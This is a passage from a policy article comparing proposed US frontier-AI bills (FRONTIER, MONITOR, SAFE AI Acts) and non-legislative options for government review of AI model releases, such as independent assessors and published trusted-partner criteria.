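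Congress has some leverage. GOLD EAGLE depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. The act lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and was due to expire again on September 30, 2026. A senior official said that without it the clearinghouse effort was "fundamentally challenged". At the start of September the House was expected to accept a Senate bill extending the act to December 11, according to Protect Democracy. The government also cites the act as a reason for withholding the framework. When Congress next renews the act, it could amend it to exclude government policies on AI.

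By December, members had also proposed three major bills on frontier AI, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They differ in what would replace informal consultation:

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would replace it with official evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards for a model to meet.
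- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace it with a license. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would replace it with permanent inspection by government evaluators working inside the companies.

The MONITOR Act would change the developer's position most clearly. Under it, OpenAI would have known in June that it needed permission and whom to ask, and could have challenged a formal refusal. But the permission requirement would also let a slow or hostile regulator hold back a model indefinitely unless the law set a deadline.

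Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could still stop a launch, but a developer would know less beforehand about what would lead them to do so. This resembles the problem with the Fable 5 order, though the power would at least come from a law written for AI. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could notice a danger months before a launch, but they might grow too close to the companies they work in, and most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

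Developers could normally challenge a new regulator's decisions as arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, unless Congress exempted the regulator as it did the export control office. None of the bills is law, and any that doesn't pass by early January will have to be reintroduced in the new Congress.

### Changes that need no new law

Some developers want the government to have a stronger but limited role. In an essay published days before the Fable 5 order, Dario Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model if a third-party assessment finds unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein notes that Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

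Agencies could provide some of that protection now. In June Just Security suggested that Commerce publish guidance on the threat it saw in Anthropic's models, what a developer must do about it, and whether other models might face the same treatment. Commerce could explain all of this without publishing a jailbreak.

One of two proposals the Federation of American Scientists made in October would have federally funded research centers act as independent assessors. The candidates include MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Pentagon. The federation admits that the extra step would take time and money. The centers' independence would also be limited, because the Pentagon would choose them and the NSA, whose work they would check, is part of the Pentagon. They would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting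 pressure from the NSA.

Under the other proposal, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does. A hospital network could then see whether it qualified and apply directly, instead of waiting for a developer to put it on a list. To show that officials applied the criteria fairly, the government would also have to report how many organizations applied and how many it rejected on each criterion, which it could do without naming them.

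Developers can continue training a model after a review and give it new abilities at little cost. Tech Policy Press recommends that any threshold, public or classified, come with a way to detect such changes and the authority to update the criteria. Otherwise, a developer could pass the review and release a substantially different model under the same name a month later.
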